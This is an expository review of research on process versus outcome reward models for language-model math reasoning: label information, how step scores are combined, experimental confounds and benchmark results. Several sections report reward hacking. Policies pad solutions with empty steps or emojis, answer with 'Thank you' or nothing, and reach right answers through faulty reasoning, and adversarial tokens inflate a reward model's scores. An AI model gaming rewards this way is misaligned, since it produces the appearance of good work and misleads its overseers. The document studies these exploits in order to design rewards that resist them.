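Process labels carry more information than outcome labels. An outcome label on a ten-step solution has two possible values, so it gives at most one bit. A process label that marks the first wrong step, or the absence of one, has eleven possible values and gives up to about 3.5 bits. A process model may therefore do better just because it has learned from more information. The control is to train both models on the same solutions with labels from the same source, then add labeled solutions to the outcome model's training set until the two sets of labels cost the same.

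Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions about the data, reinforcement learning from outcomes is harder than learning from process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. They conclude that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. A polynomial factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, it would be 400 for a 20-step solution.

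Process supervision also changes credit assignment. An outcome reward makes every step of a successful solution more probable, including needless or mistaken ones, while step rewards can discourage one bad step without discouraging the others. To isolate this effect, researchers can keep the process model's scores fixed and compare giving each score as a reward at its own step with giving the total at the end.

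Researchers also have to combine the step scores into one number, and the rule they choose can reverse a ranking, as these invented scores show.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and sound | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Long and sound | ten scores of 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One wrong step | 0.95, 0.2, 0.95, 0.95 | 3.05 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

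Adding the step scores ranks the solution with a mistake above the short correct one because the flawed solution has an extra step. Multiplying them ranks the short solution above the long one, although every step of the long one scores higher.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) isolates the effect of the rule that combines step scores into a single score for each solution. It stores 32 solutions to each problem with their step scores, replaces one with a copy of another that has had a step deleted, and records whether the selected solution changes. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so it tends to raise the product. Across seven scoring models and two sets of problems, the selection changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, which corrects for the number of steps, with an average difference of 9.6 percentage points. With one scoring model and unedited solutions,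 the two rules picked different solutions to 216 of 500 problems but got almost the same number right, 372 and 369, so final-answer accuracy alone would not have shown the difference between them.

The rule for combining step scores also affects which exploits raise the reward. An outcome check rewards lucky guesses, while summing step scores encourages a model to add extra steps. Researchers can test for this padding before training by adding needless steps to stored solutions and checking whether the total rises.

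### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a wrong step, according to human annotators.

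The final-answer error measures how well a method finds right answers, so it mainly helps show whether a reward model is better at ranking solutions by whether their answers are right. The trace error helps show whether a method exploits the final-answer check. If developers want sound reasoning, the trace error counts exactly the solutions that the check passes by mistake, which are those that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

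| Training | Selection among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
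| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcome model | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

*Results reported by Uesato and colleagues.*

The policy trained only on final answers was nearly as accurate as the one that imitated human solutions, but it had a much higher trace error, the share of right answers reached through wrong reasoning. This suggests that it exploited the final-answer check, but the evidence is limited because the two policies had different starting points and Uesato and colleagues don't report the first policy's trace error before training. A better test starts from the imitation policy and then rewards final answers. Doing so raised the trace error only from 11.4 to 12.1 percent, which was not a significant change. Training on final answers may therefore have left unsound reasoning about as common as before.

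The outcome and process models gave similar results when they selected from the same policy's solutions. With 200 annotated problems per method, a trace error near 4 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between 4.4 and 3.5 percent is within sampling error. The process model also started from the outcome model's parameters and then trained on 9,856 step labels, so it had learned from both outcome and step labels.

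The outcome model may have done well because it had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with 85 percent of the step labels but only 77 percent of the outcome labels it was trained on. The result was similar for final steps alone, so the gap probably isn't just due to sound early steps being labeled "incorrect" when the solution fails later, which the model can't predict. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer, and warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same idea by training a model to reason in writing before it judges a solution, rewarding it only for judging the outcome correctly.

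Training against the outcome model instead of the answer key lowered both kinds of error. The model is a less exact guide to final answers than the key, but it may be a better guide to sound reasoning. Some of the improvement may also have come from stricter selection. Training against the model kept only the highest-scoring of 96 solutions, while training against the answer key kept every solution with a right answer.

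### The same solutions with different labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a larger advantage for process supervision on MATH, a harder set of problems. They fine-tuned GPT-4 as both kinds of reward model and used each for best-of-n selection. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process model selected a correct answer for 78.2 percent of problems. The outcome model did only slightly better than majority voting, and it fell further behind the process model as n grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9 percent and the outcome model 63.8 percent.

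The process and outcome models were trained on different solutions. People labelled about 800,000 steps for the process model, mostly in wrong solutions that an earlier version had scored highly. The outcome model was trained on a random sample roughly ten times as large. The process model was therefore trained on the convincing mistakes that best-of-n tends to select, which could have made it harder to exploit even if the step labels added nothing.

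Lightman and colleagues addressed this by training smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. They used the large process model to produce two of the three kinds of label.

- **Step labels:** the large model marks each step right or wrong, up to the first mistake.
- **Outcome labels from the large model:** a solution is right only if every step passes.
- **Final-answer labels:** a solution is right if its answer matches the key.

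Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than final-answer labels, probably because the large model rejected solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. The step labels and the large model's outcome labels come from the same judgments and agree completely on sound solutions. The step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

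The ablation uses the same solutions, base model and source of labels for the outcome and process models, but the two sets of labels still differ in how much information they contain and how labelling errors affect training. If the large model wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound steps, it will reject about 18 percent of sound ten-step solutions. Each wrong rejection gives the outcome model a wrong label for the whole solution, while the process model still gets correct labels for the earlier steps.

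It is also unclear whether step labels improve ranking in general or remove a few exploitable errors. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the large outcome model did slightly worse as n increased, while the large process model did not. This suggests that the outcome model gave some wrong solutions very high scores. But this evidence comes from the two large models, which were trained on different data from each other.

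These are also best-of-n results, so they are weak evidence of how accurate either reward model would stay if a policy were trained against it. In the large-scale experiment, the same language model generated the candidates and the process model's training data.

### Matching the cost of labels

Lightman and colleagues argue that, without an answer key, finding the first mistake in a solution takes people no more work than deciding whether the solution is correct. With a key, however, an outcome label costs almost nothing. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes process models as far more expensive because every step needs a label. Training both kinds of model on the same solutions shows whether knowing the location of a mistake is useful. To learn whether it is worth the cost, researchers should train the outcome model on as many extra solutions as the money spent on step labels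 would buy.

Automatic labels take compute to produce. In Monte Carlo estimation, a language model completes a solution several times from each step, and the step counts as right if any completion reaches the right answer. With eight completions after each of the first nine steps, a ten-step solution needs 72 completions, or about as much text as 36 full solutions. An outcome model given the same compute could learn from 36 full solutions instead.

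*MASPRM* (2025) compares closely matched process and outcome models for teams of language models. It trains both on the same sampled runs with similar settings, but the outcome model uses only the runs' final results. Other recent comparisons are less closely matched. *SPRM* (2026) notes that its baselines differ in architecture, base model and source of supervision, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to step labels alone.

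*ScalePRM* (2025) controls for another confound by training three verifiers. The first judges only the answer, the second judges each step, and the third also writes its reasons before each judgment. Without the second, readers couldn't tell whether any advantage of the third over the first came from judging steps or from writing reasons.

### Process models that judge the answer

A process reward model can score well on best-of-n without judging the reasoning steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on labels from different sources. They tested the models with best-of-8 on seven benchmarks and with ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none.

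| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

*Results reported by Zhang and colleagues.*

The two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders. The Monte Carlo and judge labels cover the same solutions, so differences in training solutions can't explain why the order of those two reverses. The best-of-8 differences are small, though. About two thirds of the one-point gap between Monte Carlo and human labels comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, and majority voting scored 66.2 percent, higher than all three models.

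Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many solutions in which policies reach right answers through wrong steps. A process model that gives these solutions low scores may lose accuracy in best-of-n, while one that judges only the answer can still select them. Four public process models gave their lowest step score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 percent of responses. By itself, this is weak evidence that they judge mainly the answer, since a model that estimates whether all the steps so far are right should often be least confident at the end. But on solutions with right answers and wrong steps, a process model trained on public Monte Carlo labels found the error only 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.2 percent for one trained on human labels.

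The contrast is even clearer between two 72-billion-parameter models. In best-of-8, the outcome model scored 68.9 percent and the process model 69.3 percent. On ProcessBench, they scored 38.9 and 78.3. The process model is therefore hardly better for developers who want only right answers, but much better for those who want sound reasoning.

These comparisons depend on how the step scores are combined into one score for the solution. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores in their main best-of-8 tests, but found that using only the last step's score works better for models trained on Monte Carlo labels. Those labels estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so the last score already reflects the whole solution. For models trained on human or judge labels, multiplying the scores or taking the minimum worked better. A test that uses one rule for every model therefore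 partly measures how well the rule suits the labels.

### Rewarding needless steps

A policy trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit the rule that combines step scores into a reward. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with PPO, adding a process model's step scores to a reward for right answers. A right answer earned 5 points and each step could earn up to 1, so five needless steps could earn as much as a right answer. The policy learned to add short, empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji.

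They tried two repairs. Clipping replaces each step score r_k with

min(r_k − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. Good steps earn nothing and bad steps lose points, so padding can't raise the total. The other repair rewards differences:

r_k − r_{k+1}

The second-to-last step's reward is its full score, and the last step gets no process reward. For example, if the scores before the last step are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The rewards from any of these steps onward add up to that step's score, so the total equals the first step's score, however many steps follow.

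| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Right answers | 30.6% |
| Right answers and outcome model | 30.6% |
| Right answers and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Right answers and differences | 30.7% |
| Right answers, clipping and differences | 31.4% |

*Accuracy when the policy always chooses the most probable token. The result for summed scores is from the end of the first pass through the data, and the other training results are from the end of the fifth (Gao, Xu and colleagues).*

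The process model stayed the same, so better judgment of individual steps can't explain the recovery. Clipping the step scores may still rank whole solutions better than the raw sum does, because it doesn't reward padding. Taking differences between adjacent step scores can't improve the ranking, because the differences add up to the first step's score, which carries little information about the rest of the solution. Differences must help by removing the reward for extra steps and by changing which steps get credit.

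It is less clear whether the repaired scores add anything to the reward for right answers. Using both repairs raised accuracy by 0.9 points, which is about the size of the sampling error on MATH's 5,000 test problems. But Gao, Xu and colleagues found improvements in nearly every comparison across six policies, so chance is a less likely explanation. They also tried normalizing the step scores. Accuracy was 29.7 percent after two passes but 12.4 percent after five, a drop that a shorter experiment would have missed.

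*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defends process rewards by citing a theorem on potential-based shaping, which guarantees that certain extra rewards don't change which policy is best. The theorem requires the extra reward for each step to equal the change in some fixed measure of progress. If that measure is zero at the end of every solution, the extra rewards add up to the same total for every solution to a problem. Raw step scores don't meet the theorem's requirement, so it doesn't rule out padding.

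### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used the same process reward model to compare two ways of assigning credit. Their method, PURE, finds the lowest-scoring step in a solution, assigns its score to that step and every earlier one, and assigns zero to later steps. For example, if a mistake in the third step gives it the lowest score, the first three steps all receive that score and the rest receive zero.

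| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Credit under the sum | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Credit under the minimum | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards reinforces the opening steps even when the solution fails. In the experiments, this taught the policy to write preliminary thoughts that scored well without ever solving the problem. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30 percent, down from 39.5 percent before training. Using the minimum step reward instead, the policy reached 49.3 percent, similar to the 48.3 percent it reached when rewarded for correct answers.

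PURE changes both how step scores are combined and which steps get credit. Researchers could separate these effects by also testing the minimum step score as a single reward for the whole solution.

Reward hacking returned at about training step 270, when the policy began to write "Thank you" or nothing, and the process model scored these responses highly. The process model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues also found that one way of calculating the average reward penalized solutions with many steps, which led the policy to write everything as one very long step. Changing the reward calculation can prevent that exploit and the endless preliminary thoughts, but the empty answers exploit a weakness in the process model itself.

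Supplying correct answers for a tenth of the training problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3 percent. About nine tenths of this gain came from AMC23, which has only 40 questions. Cheng and colleagues also report accuracy at the best saved checkpoint, which leaves out any later collapse.

### Exploits that stored solutions miss

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested public process models on stored solutions and then trained policies against them. Its benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, alters ProcessBench solutions in eight ways. Rewording a solution or making it more or less wordy usually changed its score by less than 0.1. Pairing a solution with the wrong question typically lowered its score by about 0.8 with the Skywork model but hardly at all with the Qwen model.

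Tiwari and colleagues next trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems with the process score as its only reward. The score rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 percent, and they attribute 43 percent of the gain in reward to style. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning with Skywork, while with Qwen it wrote very little, much like the policy in Cheng and colleagues' late runs. The earlier tests on stored solutions, where the process models had seemed insensitive to style, didn't include the styles the policy learned in training. The problems may have been too hard for such a small policy under any reward, so training it with a reward for right answers would be a useful control.

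Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that raise the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token sequence raised the average score given by a small Skywork model from 0.24 to 0.95. The same kind of search lowered Qwen's average score from 0.66 to 0.44. They suggest that Qwen is protected because its score is the minimum of the step scores, whereas their Skywork score uses only the last step. But they also put the tokens after the solution for Skywork and before it for Qwen, so placement could also explain the difference. Scoring Skywork by its lowest step, with the tokens in the same place, would test their explanation.

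A process reward model that resists wordiness can still be vulnerable to extra steps. *EST-PRM* (2026) altered 4,687 solutions without changing whether they were correct. Qwen's process reward model was mainly vulnerable to added steps, while Skywork's was mainly sensitive to the position of steps.

Overall step accuracy can hide a model's failure to recognize wrong steps, because most steps are right. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that one model recognized 95 percent of right steps but only 31 percent of wrong ones. In the human-labelled data that Lightman and colleagues released, 73 percent of steps are right. On data with that mix, the model's overall accuracy would be 78 percent, only 5 points higher than if it approved every step.

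A process model's value also depends on the policy. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues) tested seven language models and found that process models improved the results of ordinary instruction-tuned mathematics models but didn't help reasoning models and sometimes worsened their results.

### Faster learning and wider exploration

Process rewards can speed up training without ranking answers better, as can a reward model with widely spread scores. Cheng and colleagues found that policies trained with process rewards needed about 30 percent as many training steps to reach the accuracy of a policy rewarded only for right answers.

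Speed may account for part of the gap that *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports on GSM8K. A small model solved 33.1 percent of problems before training, 53.8 percent after training on outcome rewards and 63.7 percent after training on process rewards. With a mixture containing 10 percent process reward, it solved 49.3 percent, less than with outcome rewards alone. If process rewards only added useful information, a small amount should not have lowered the score, so differences between runs or in the scale of the two rewards may matter too.

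*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained agents to analyse data. The outcome-only policy stopped improving after about 200 steps, as its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell to about 0.12. With process rewards, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising, so the policy may have improved because it kept exploring. Researchers could test this by adding a bonus for varied answers to the outcome-only run, tuned to keep entropy near 0.18, and continuing both runs until accuracy levels off.
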